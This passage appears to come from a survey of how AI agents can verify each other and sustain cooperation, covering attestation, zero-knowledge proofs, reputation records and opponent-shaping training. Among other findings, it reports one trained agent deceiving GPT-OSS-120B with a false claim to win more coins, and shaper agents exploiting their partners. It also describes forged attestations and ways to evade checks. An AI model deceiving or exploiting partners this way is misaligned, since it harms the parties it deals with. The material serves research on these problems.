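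Zhang, Li and Wang also prove, for a simplified model, that cheap fine-tuning can't make a small model match a larger one on every possible question. But an imitator only has to match the larger model on the kinds of question that testers ask. The fingerprint is not a costly signal in Spence's sense, because forging it is cheap and a principal can spread the cost of one round of fine-tuning over every later interaction.

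### Attestation by hardware

*Attestation* provides evidence about the program itself, so it doesn't depend on how the program answers test questions. It usually relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified.

When a program starts in the protected area, the chip calculates a *hash* of it, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. A partner who wants to check the program sends a random number. The chip signs the hash and the number together, and the partner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply.

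In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

A more serious weakness is that a principal who wants to fake an attestation may own the machine and so have physical access to its chip, unlike most people who threaten a data centre's security. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could recover secret keys from up-to-date Intel machines. It also showed that an attacker could use such keys to forge attestations and make an unprotected AI program look protected.

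Lu and colleagues set this approach aside because users can't apply it without the provider's help. That is less of an obstacle between agents, because a principal whose agent really cooperates has a reason to help others verify it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show, without a trusted chip, that a model produced an answer. The principal first publishes a short code that commits it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the input produces that answer. The partner can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation.

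Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving every message in a negotiation with dozens of messages would take hours, although the agents could prove only the most important decision. Some methods need less computation. The provider commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, and someone with the same weights can check the record by repeating some of them.

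A proof of this kind covers only the calculation. It doesn't show that anyone has examined the committed weights, or that the agent will act on the answer. If part of the input is private, that part may contain an instruction to defect, and the proof will still be valid.

### From identity to conduct

Even perfect evidence of a model's weights is not enough to predict much of its behavior. Lu and colleagues measured how much services that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B differed from the model's default configuration in their approach to coding tasks, in units of ordinary variation. The median difference was 4.6 to 13.5 for three honest configurations with the original weights, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three services with altered weights.

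One model, altered to stop refusing requests, had coding habits closer to the default model's than the original weights did under some permitted settings. The tasks didn't measure cooperation, but the results show that the same weights can behave differently under different settings, and that models with an important difference in conduct can look alike in routine work.

In those tests, the auditor controlled the tasks and the software that connected the model to its tools. When two agents negotiate, the other principal controls that software as well. An attestation meant to establish how an agent will act must therefore cover much more than the weights.

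| If the attestation omits | The principal could |
|---|---|
| Weights and their precision | use another model for the decisive step |
| Instructions and memory | add an order to break the agreement |
| Tools and surrounding software | cancel a payment after the model approves it |
| Who may give the agent new orders | change its instructions after the check |
| The link between program and action | attest one agent and let another act |

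If the attestation covered all of this, agents could follow CliqueBot's rule and cooperate only with partners whose attested hash matches their own. Attestation would let agents apply this rule, but would not itself make them cooperate. Without the rule, two attested copies of GPT 5.4 mini, which defected at every similarity score in Kundu and colleagues' tests, would probably defect against each other.

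CliqueBot's strictness would be an even bigger problem here. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions, and their memories change with every conversation, so their hashes would never match. A list of permitted configurations, like the one Lu and colleagues use, would relax the rule, but it couldn't cover every possible set of instructions and memories.

Attesting only a small program that controls the decisive action may be more practical. In a sale, the program could hold the buyer's payment and release it when the goods arrive. Both sides could read the program beforehand, and the models could then negotiate while keeping their instructions and memories private. This works only if the program can detect cooperation. It could confirm that a parcel has arrived, but not that an agent hired to give advice has given the best advice it could.

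## Reputation records

A *reputation record* describes how an agent has treated others, including how its earlier advice turned out. New partners who can't check the agent's advice in advance can read this record without seeing the agent's model, instructions or memory. Researchers call cooperation based on such records *indirect reciprocity* because the agents who reward or punish someone's conduct did not experience it themselves.

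Partners read an agent's record before it moves, so a defection can change only how later partners act. As with tit-for-tat, an agent that defects in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example gains 1 now and loses 2 each time a later partner defects in response. One later partner who retaliates with probability at least one half is therefore enough to deter it. But here the retaliation has to come from strangers, who know only what the record shows.

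### Why actions alone are not enough

The simplest record lists only an agent's own actions. Suppose an agent with a clean record meets a known defector. It gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But if it defects, its next partner will see only the defection and will defect in response, which lowers the agent's payoff by 2. The agent therefore does better by cooperating with the defector, and the defector goes unpunished.

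*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes how defectors can take over a population when reputations are private. Agents that refuse to help defectors get bad reputations themselves, while agents that help everyone don't, so the unconditional helpers spread. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) describes a related problem. A partner's record does not affect an agent's own future. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does, and marks the agent's record the same way whoever the partner is. So an agent that treats partners with good and bad records differently must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

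Cooperation can persist even when agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose everyone cooperates with a partner whose last action was cooperation, and tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate with one whose last action was defection. If defecting gains an agent 1 now and has a one-half chance of losing it 2 in its next interaction, the agent does equally well either way. Satoru Takahashi used equilibria of this type in 2010 to show that a community can sustain full cooperation when players see only their partners' past play. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that these equilibria generally fail if even a few members of the population follow fixed strategies of their own.

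The alternative is to record whom the agent was facing as well. Observers then need a *social norm*, a rule for judging each action in its context. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* compares four norms that researchers often study:

| Action | Scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | good | good | good | good |
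| Defects against a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

Scoring depends only on the action. Under simple standing and stern judging, the agent in the example keeps its good reputation when it defects against the defector, so it gains 1 by punishing and loses nothing later.

However, these norms require much more information. To judge whether a defection was justified, an observer has to know whether the victim had a good reputation. That depends on how the victim treated its own earlier partners, and on those partners' reputations, and so on indefinitely. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have this information.

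### Judging from a small sample

Heller and Mohlin studied cooperation between agents that have much less information about each other. In their model, members of a very large population meet at random, and each sees a few actions drawn at random from its partner's whole history. A small share of the population follows fixed strategies, so a sample that includes defections is evidence that the partner may defect again.

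Suppose each agent sees two of its partner's past actions and defects only if both were defections. An agent that defects in a share *d* of its interactions meets retaliation with probability *d*². In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns 2 + *d* − 2*d*² on average. This is highest when *d* is one quarter, where the agent earns 2.125, compared with 2 if it never defects. So some agents must also punish a single defection to make occasional defection unprofitable.

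But if all of them did, defections would multiply. Each action appears in two later samples on average, so one defection would lead to two more, and those two would lead to four.

The solution is to punish a single defection only some of the time, with probability one quarter in the running example. Each defection then leads to half a defection in response, on average, so the agent loses the same 1 that it gained. Retaliation also dies out, because that average is below one.

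Whether this arrangement is robust depends on the payoffs. Let *x* be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and *y* what it gains by defecting against a defector, both measured in units of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When *y* is larger than *x*, an agent that sees a bad sample has an extra reason to defect, so it is willing to punish. Heller and Mohlin proved that in this case, agents who see at least two actions can sustain full cooperation in essentially only one way. They cooperate after seeing no defections, sometimes defect after seeing one, and always defect after seeing two or more.

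When *x* is larger, agents gain most by defecting against partners with good records, who are the most likely to cooperate. Partners then treat an agent that always defects at least as well as any other agent, and mutual defection is the only remaining equilibrium.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, *x* and *y* are both 1. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium in this borderline case, but it is not *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a small group of agents who play differently may do no worse than the rest. Cooperation becomes more robust if the payoff for cooperating alone falls from 0 to −2, which raises *y* to 3. In Heller and Mohlin's example with these payoffs, the agents with fixed strategies choose their moves by coin toss. An agent that sees one defection in a sample of two should assign a probability of one third to facing one of them, and the probability of punishment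 falls to one sixth.

Heller and Mohlin also compared records that show different things about each sampled interaction. The conditions below apply to samples of at least two interactions and leave out borderline cases.

| What the record shows | Cooperation can survive if |
|---|---|
| The agent's own action | *x* < *y* |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | 2*x* < 1 + *y* |
| Both sides' actions | 2*x* < 1 + *y* |
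| The agent's action, but only when the other side cooperated | always |

The second kind of record might arise when each side blames the other and nobody can tell who is right. Every defection then marks both the defector and its victim, so retaliation spreads twice as fast. The condition in the second and third rows requires a lone defector to gain less than half of what its victim loses. In the running example, the defector gains 1 and the victim loses 2, which is again exactly on the border.

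Surprisingly, showing both sides' actions doesn't help more. When temptation is strong, retaliation has to be frequent, so most agents seen defecting against a cooperator are conditional cooperators who were punishing someone. An agent seen in mutual defection is more likely to be a real defector. Agents reading the records therefore have more reason to distrust those that defected against defectors than those that defected against cooperators, and deterrence fails.

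The last kind of record avoids this by leaving out how an agent treated defectors, so punishing a defector doesn't affect the agent's reputation. Cooperation can then survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma that Heller and Mohlin consider. But the record keeper has to know whether the other side cooperated. If that is in dispute, the record amounts to the kind in the second row. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all four kinds of record.

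Clark and colleagues found a stricter condition for an even simpler record, a count of an agent's defections. Mistakes also add to the count, which never goes down. Two agents cooperate if both counts are below some limit, and otherwise both defect. If the limit is too low, mistakes soon give nearly everyone a bad record, but if it is too high, agents with clean records can defect many times without consequences.

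An agent that is one step below the limit must also be willing to defect against a partner with a bad record, even though doing so ruins its own record. It is willing only if protecting itself is worth a lot, specifically if *x* < *y*/(1 + *y*). The Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example has *x* = *y* = 1, so it fails this condition because 1 is not less than 1/2. With *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 2.5, the condition holds, and up to about 71% of a population of long-lived agents can be cooperators when mistakes are rare.

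### When observers disagree

Norms such as stern judging work well if everyone agrees on who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated populations whose members form their own opinions of one another. In each round, one member decides whether to help another. Each of the others has a 90% chance of seeing the decision and, if they see it, a 5% chance of misreading it.

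An error about one agent's reputation can spread to the reputations of others. Suppose agent A wrongly believes that agent C is bad and refuses to help it. Observers who consider C good now think A is bad. If one of them later refuses to help A, those who still think A is good will disapprove of that refusal too.

Hilbe and colleagues tested the "leading eight", the norms that earlier research had found to sustain cooperation when opinions are public. Under stern judging, one of the eight, opinions became random. This persists because, if half the observers think a recipient is good and half think it is bad, half will approve of helping it and half will approve of refusing. An agent's reputation is therefore equally likely to be good or bad, whatever it does. According to *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), earlier work proved that with private opinions and errors, the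 average reputation under stern judging is one half for every strategy, including constant defection.

The simulations also let agents switch to always helping or never helping, and the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up. Under these conditions, four of the eight norms, including stern judging and simple standing, were in use less than 1% of the time. The most successful norm, consistent standing, was in use 89% of the time. It differs from stern judging in that two agents with bad reputations should cooperate with each other. Even where it was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

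One remedy is a central authority that judges each action and publishes the result, so that everyone has the same opinion. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies which norms are stable under such an authority, even when it makes errors. Software agents could consult a shared registry more easily than people can. But if the registry only records actions without judging them, agents built on different models might still judge the same defection differently.

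Another remedy is to replace "good" and "bad" with a graded score, so that one misread action doesn't reverse an opinion. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues studied this approach in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023).

Michel-Mata and colleagues instead let observers look at several actions before they judge. Under their simplest successful rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer looks at two actions and considers the agent good if at least one was good. In their main example, agents who intend to help fail 2% of the time, and observers misjudge 2% of actions. An agent that always tries to help then looks bad in about 4% of single observations, but in only about 0.15% of pairs. Under the scoring norm, a constant defector is judged good about 4% of the time. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, it would therefore earn 1.08 on average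 among agents who follow this rule, while the rule's followers would earn nearly 2.

When the benefit was five times the cost, populations that settled on this rule cooperated more than 99.8% of the time under both scoring and stern judging. Judging on two observations without forgiveness did worse than judging on one, because it doubled the chance of seeing an isolated mistake. Judging on several observations succeeded for benefits between 1.5 and 10 times the cost, as long as errors were not too common. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hilbe and colleagues, whose observers made more errors and updated their opinions after every action they saw.

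The rule can sustain cooperation but can't start it. Under stern judging, some constant defectors get good reputations by defecting against one another, so a few newcomers who look twice can't spread among them. Agents can also exploit the rule with the part-time defection that earned 2.125 in the earlier calculation. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that agents who help at random can invade a population in which everyone forgives once, but a mixture of forgiving and strict observers can keep them out. Heller and Mohlin's agents solve the same problem by sometimes punishing a single defection.

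When agents could choose how many observations to use, with no penalty for using more, most populations ended up using the smallest number above one. Agents who used more observations judged others more accurately, but this let agents who used fewer defect against them occasionally and still keep a good reputation.

### How language models use records

In the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways to make cooperation pay. Six language models played four games: the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player does best by slightly undercutting the other's price. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They kept the games and models the same and changed only the arrangement under which the models played:

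- Under *repetition*, the same players met again after each round with a probability of 80%, and saw the last three rounds.
- Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round and saw information about their new partner's last three rounds.
- Under *mediation*, players could let a third party choose their action, according to a published plan that depended on who else had delegated.
- Under *contracts*, players could agree on payments to one another that depended on their actions.

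For the last two, the models proposed plans or contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The basic reputation record showed a partner's own recent interactions. The extended record also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done, and what their partners had done before them. An observer needs this kind of information to decide whether a defection was justified. The table gives average payoffs across all four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

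| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Extended reputation | 0.23 |
| Basic reputation | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

All of these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation in equilibrium, but both kinds of reputation did much worse than the rest in practice. The extra information in the extended version didn't help and may have hurt, although the difference between the two versions' scores is no larger than the reported uncertainty in either score.

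The models punished bad records but didn't reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent with such partners has little reason to build a good record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash also defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, when no agent had a record yet, which gave many agents a bad record from the start.

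Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average payoff of the six under repetition and contracts, but the lowest under both kinds of reputation. This may be partly because it readily cooperates with strangers.

Tewolde suggests that an agent faces a simple choice under contracts and mediation, but under reputation it must work out what a partner's history means. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more when they saw a shorter history. They also had no way to agree on a norm for judging histories. Tewolde therefore treats the ranking of arrangements as a comparison of particular designs. A registry that published a verdict along with the history might do better.

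When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful models became more common, cooperation rose under repetition, mediation and contracts, and average payoffs reached at least 0.99. They could not run this calculation for reputation because each result depended on a changing mix of partners.

### New names for old defectors

A record deters defection only if the agent can't discard it. If agents can take new names at will and partners trust newcomers, an agent can defect, drop its name and start again. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, it earns 3 every time, while honest agents earn 2.

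In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem of agents changing names to escape a bad reputation. One answer is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established members at first. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate once with a partner that defects, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. An agent that gains 1 by defecting and then changes its name therefore loses 2 as a newcomer. Honest newcomers also lose 2, and each such meeting yields a joint payoff of 3 instead of 4. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves much more cooperation than the one in which newcomers pay their dues.

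An entry fee lets members trust newcomers immediately. With a fee of 1.5 per name, an agent that defects and changes its name each time earns 1.5 per interaction, while an honest agent that keeps its name for ten interactions earns an average of 1.85 per interaction. But an honest agent that needs only one interaction would earn 0.5, less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, so it stays away. Friedman and Resnick found that fees exclude such participants, who have little to gain. The fee also has to be higher if bad reports arrive slowly, because an agent that can defect five times before anyone finds out gains 5 per name.

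Another proposal is to give each participant one free name that it can't replace, and to use encryption so that the name doesn't reveal who is behind it. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because a principal can start a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one. Attestation could show that the agents behind two names run the same program, but not whether they belong to the same principal.

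### Fake and selective reports

A principal with many names can also have its agents praise one another. Suppose a share *f* of the interactions in a defector's record are invented cooperation with accomplices. A partner that samples two interactions and forgives one defection will trust the defector with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)². In the running example, constant defection is advantageous if partners trust the defector more than half the time, so inventing about 29% of the record is enough. Forgiveness protects honest agents from errors but makes invented praise more effective. If partners required two clean interactions, the defector would have to invent about 71% of the record.

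A fee on every recorded interaction would make false praise more expensive, and a registry could give little weight to reports from names that deal mainly with each other. Neither measure stops false complaints. If the record shows only whether an interaction went badly, an attacker can damage a competitor's record without lying. It can defect against the competitor, gain 1 if the competitor cooperates, and leave a bad mark on both records. The attacker can then discard its name, but the competitor has to keep its own.

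Agents may also be able to leave things out of their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who choose which signals about their past conduct to include. When players' expected lifespans are neither very short nor very long, they can sustain some cooperation if defection is more tempting against cooperators, but none if it is more tempting against defectors. This is nearly the reverse of what Heller and Mohlin, and Clark and colleagues, found for records that agents can't edit. So a designer can't predict from the payoffs alone whether a record will support cooperation, because that also depends on who controls its contents.

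### Spending a good record

An agent can build up a good record honestly and then use it for one large defection. Suppose that after each interaction there is a 90% chance of another, so an agent can expect nine more. If everyone defects against an agent with a bad record, that agent loses 1 in each later interaction, for an expected total of 9. It would gain only 1 by defecting in an ordinary interaction. But if the payoffs in one interaction were twenty times as large, it would gain 20 by defecting, which is more than the 9 it would lose, even if its record contained a thousand honest small deals.

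Partners can protect themselves by limiting the size of a deal to what the agent would lose if it lost its reputation, or by splitting a large deal into smaller ones. The record would have to show how much was at stake each time, since cooperation in small deals is weak evidence about large ones. If partners sample from an agent's whole history, a long record also hides recent changes. An agent that cooperates 100 times and then defects ten times in a row still has a 91% cooperative history, and two random draws from it would both be defections less than 1% of the time.

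### When the agent behind the record changes

A principal can replace an agent's model or instructions and keep its name. The first partners after the change then see a record of the old version's conduct, which may differ from the new version's even if nobody intends to deceive. In peralice's experiment, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1, so the old record would have made the new version look worse than it was. With a different update, the old record could as easily make the new version look better than it is.

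Starting a new record after every update would solve this problem but bring back the earlier one, because anyone could discard a bad reputation simply by updating their agent. Honest developers would also have to start again as untrusted newcomers each time they improved theirs. A registry could instead keep one record for the principal and label each interaction with the version that took part, and attestation could help verify those labels. Partners would then know which interactions are evidence about the current version.

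The older interactions would still matter, because a record gives the principal something to lose as well as helping partners predict what an agent will do. If a new version defects, the principal's name suffers, so the principal has a reason to test the version before releasing it, even though partners know nothing about it yet. That reason disappears if the principal is about to leave the market or sell the name.

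## Whether learning agents find cooperation

Testing a new version of an agent helps only if training can produce one that cooperates. People wrote programs such as CliqueBot and DupocBot with a particular equilibrium in mind. Training a neural network instead starts from random or general-purpose behavior and changes it in small steps towards whatever earns a higher reward. This process may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists.

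### The bootstrapping problem

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1. Suppose the agent passes its partner's test only if it cooperates, and the partner cooperates with probability *a* after a pass and *b* after a fail. Cooperating then raises the agent's expected payoff by 2(*a* − *b*) through the partner's response, so it is worthwhile only if *a* − *b* is above one half.

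An untrained network hardly responds to the test result, so *a* and *b* are nearly equal and its partner learns to defect. Starting to respond wouldn't help the network, because cooperating after a pass would lower its payoff by 1 and the partner wouldn't reward it. Both end up defecting, and neither can do better by changing alone.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a bootstrapping problem for learning agents. A policy of cooperating only with similar partners is the best reply to a partner with the same kind of policy, but the best reply to any other partner is to defect.

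### Pretraining with copies and random partners

The same paper tested whether neural networks could overcome this problem in a difference game, where each network sees only a noisy score of how different the two networks' policies are. To make the moves themselves hard to learn, the researchers made each one a function that turns ten numbers into three. A network cooperates to the extent that its outputs match one fixed function's, and defects to the extent that they match another's.

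Full cooperation lowers a network's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 sample inputs, plus a random error. A network that starts to defect will therefore normally look different from a cooperative partner.

Before the networks met, each trained separately with two kinds of partner. One was an exact copy of itself, which returned any cooperation, so the network learned to cooperate when the difference was zero. The other was a network with random parameters, which didn't reward cooperation, so the first network learned to defect when the difference was large. This pretraining took about 30 seconds per network on a laptop.

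The two networks then took turns learning. Each adjusted its parameters to raise its own payoff while the other stayed fixed.

| | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 | 26 |
| Runs ending in partial cooperation | 26 | 0 |
| Average payoff | −2.77 | −5.26 |

An average of −2.77 is a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. Without pretraining, the average fell below −5 because the networks didn't exactly match the function for defection. With pretraining, the two networks' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which is consistent with the theorem that the best equilibria of such games are fair.

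The cooperative outcomes also seem to be equilibria, at least against small changes. After training, the researchers made 10,000 random changes to each network's parameters. In all but one of the successful runs, none of these changes improved the changed network's payoff.

Pretraining has several weaknesses, though. The networks cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly became less cooperative once they trained against each other. A partner with random parameters is a poor model of a trained defector, which may look much more like a cooperator. A network that has learned to reject only random partners may therefore cooperate with partners that are too different from it. Because both networks received the same pretraining, the experiment doesn't show what happens if one principal skips it.

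### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Opponent shaping* accounts for the partner's learning and for how one agent's behavior affects what the other learns. A well-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). As OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* explains, a LOLA agent models how its own policy affects its partner's next update, and how that update affects its own future payoff.

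Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇*V*₂)

Here ∇*V*₂ is the direction in which the partner would change its parameters to raise its own payoff, and η is the step size that the LOLA learner assumes the partner uses. This direction depends partly on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can influence it.

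*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. A proposer offers to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and a responder can reject the uneven split, leaving both with nothing. An ordinary learner playing the responder always moves towards accepting, since $2 is better than nothing. But the proposer does better with even splits if the responder accepts fewer than five in eight uneven ones. A LOLA learner can take this into account and become less willing to accept.

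Hutter then studied learners that can see how their partner decides. Two agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and update their parameters after each game. Each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 40 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent can predict how the other will play against it and respond to the prediction. As with εGroundedFairBot, each must act without a prediction with a small probability, so that the chain of predictions ends.

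Only four probabilities describe each agent: how often it makes a prediction, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and when it makes no prediction. Some settings closely match εGroundedFairBot, but ordinary learners ended up always defecting.

The learning agents didn't maintain cooperation even when they started close to εGroundedFairBot. Against such a partner, an agent does slightly better by always cooperating than by copying its predicted action, because copying an occasional defection leads to more defections. Both agents therefore began to predict less often. This weakened each agent's incentive to cooperate, and cooperation started to break down after a few hundred updates.

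LOLA learners kept responding to their predictions and earned about 29 each after 1,000 updates. When η, the step size each agent assumed its partner used, was far below the partner's real step size, the agents behaved like ordinary learners and defected. They cooperated most reliably when η was about three times the real step size. A principal gained little by giving its agent a much larger η, so principals had little reason in this game to keep raising it to outdo each other.

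In the game of Chicken, however, LOLA often led to conflict. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. Each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. A LOLA learner with η = 3 averaged 33 against one with η = 1, which averaged 9.8. When both used η = 3, they averaged only about 21. With a simplified version of the method and large values of η, each learner predicted that the other would swerve, and both could end up going straight.

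Hutter's agents also started with much of the problem solved. They could calculate each other's updates exactly, and they didn't have to learn how to predict their partner or what cooperation was. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested LOLA on a harder game without pretraining. LOLA was much less reliable there, and could unlearn cooperation after learning it. The paper tried 128 settings, and in 20 further runs with the most successful one, both networks ended up doing better than mutual defection 12 times. The improvement lasted throughout the final 5,000 of 30,000 steps in only 5 of those 12 runs.

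### Shaping between language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made all the language models it tested greedy, including those that had cooperated at first. The experiments used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three repeated games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral names for the moves. Language models start with more knowledge of social behavior than a random network, which might help them avoid the bootstrapping problem, but the training removed this advantage.

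The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that doesn't require LOLA's more demanding calculations. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for an agent than expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Leaving out the discounting of future and past rounds, the new method instead uses

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

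where β controls the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the second term reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

One test was Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins. Each has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both hands and demands are revealed before the next round, so each player learns whether the other lied or made a greedy demand. The table shows average payoffs per round for agents trained with Advantage Alignment (labelled "reciprocal"), by ordinary methods ("greedy"), or to maximise the players' combined payoff ("cooperative").

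| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocal agents lost little to greedy ones and earned much more with each other. When the researchers trained a new agent only to maximise its own payoff against a fixed reciprocal agent, it learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

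The method failed in two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play, and in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, which broke down into malformed output. Training also requires information about how well each action turned out for the partner, which independent principals might not share, although the finished agent doesn't need it. In one game, removing practice against earlier versions of the agent lowered the average payoff from about 111 to 83, close to the greedy level.

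Opponent shaping can also produce exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, and each received a payoff of 1 per round. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which updated its parameters only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn how its own play affected the partner's learning.

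The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. During training, the shaper cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. The partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but its training had led it away from that policy.

Shaping helped both players, however, in the Stag Hunt, a game where both do best by cooperating. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 on average, while a shaper and its partner each earned 3.96. A principal who sees that another agent uses opponent shaping therefore also needs to know what payoff that agent is maximising.

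### Inferring the partner during play

Shaping normally requires one agent to observe or calculate changes in the other's parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this may be unnecessary if agents can adapt within a single game. A network that processes a whole sequence of moves can adapt its behavior to them without changing its parameters. This is called *in-context learning*, and language models also do it.

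The researchers trained small networks on a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 100 rounds, with each payoff 1 lower than in the running example. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple partners. Each simple partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A network had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone.

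Networks trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both an ordinary reinforcement learning method and a new one. In the new method, a network predicts the rest of the game and favours moves with higher predicted payoffs. This method is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues described. The researchers averaged their results over ten runs with different random starting points.

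Their explanation relies on *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation a partner's best reply while keeping most of the benefit. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.2 per round, while one that always defects soon earns only 1. A partner that adapts will therefore cooperate, and the extorter will earn 2.4 per round.

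The researchers tested this explanation in stages:

1. They trained a network only against the simple partners. It learned to identify each partner's strategy during a game and to shift towards the best reply.
2. They fixed that network's parameters and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort it. With the running example's payoffs, the extorter earned about 1.9 per round with the new training method and 2.25 with the ordinary one. Mutual cooperation would have paid each side 2.
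3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's pressure led the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then reinforced this change.

The example above shows why the last stage is possible. Each extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but the extorter's response raises it by 1.2 on average. If both agents respond to cooperation this way, both have a reason to cooperate more. In the full experiment, many of the simple partners don't reward cooperation, which keeps the networks from becoming unconditional cooperators.

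When the researchers removed the simple partners, the networks learned to defect. They also defected when the researchers kept the simple partners but gave each network its partner's identity. A network with this information from the start has less need to adapt during a game, so its partner has less to gain from extortion.

The label gave a simple partner's exact strategy but identified a learning network only as a learning network, whether it cooperated or defected. Although this added transparency seemed to prevent cooperation, the experiment doesn't show that accurate information about a learning partner's policy would have the same effect.

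Pairs of extorters trained with the ordinary method first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection. The networks were small, and the researchers studied only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a one-shot game, an agent has no earlier moves to learn from, so it would need some other source of evidence about its partner.

### Language models as readers of code

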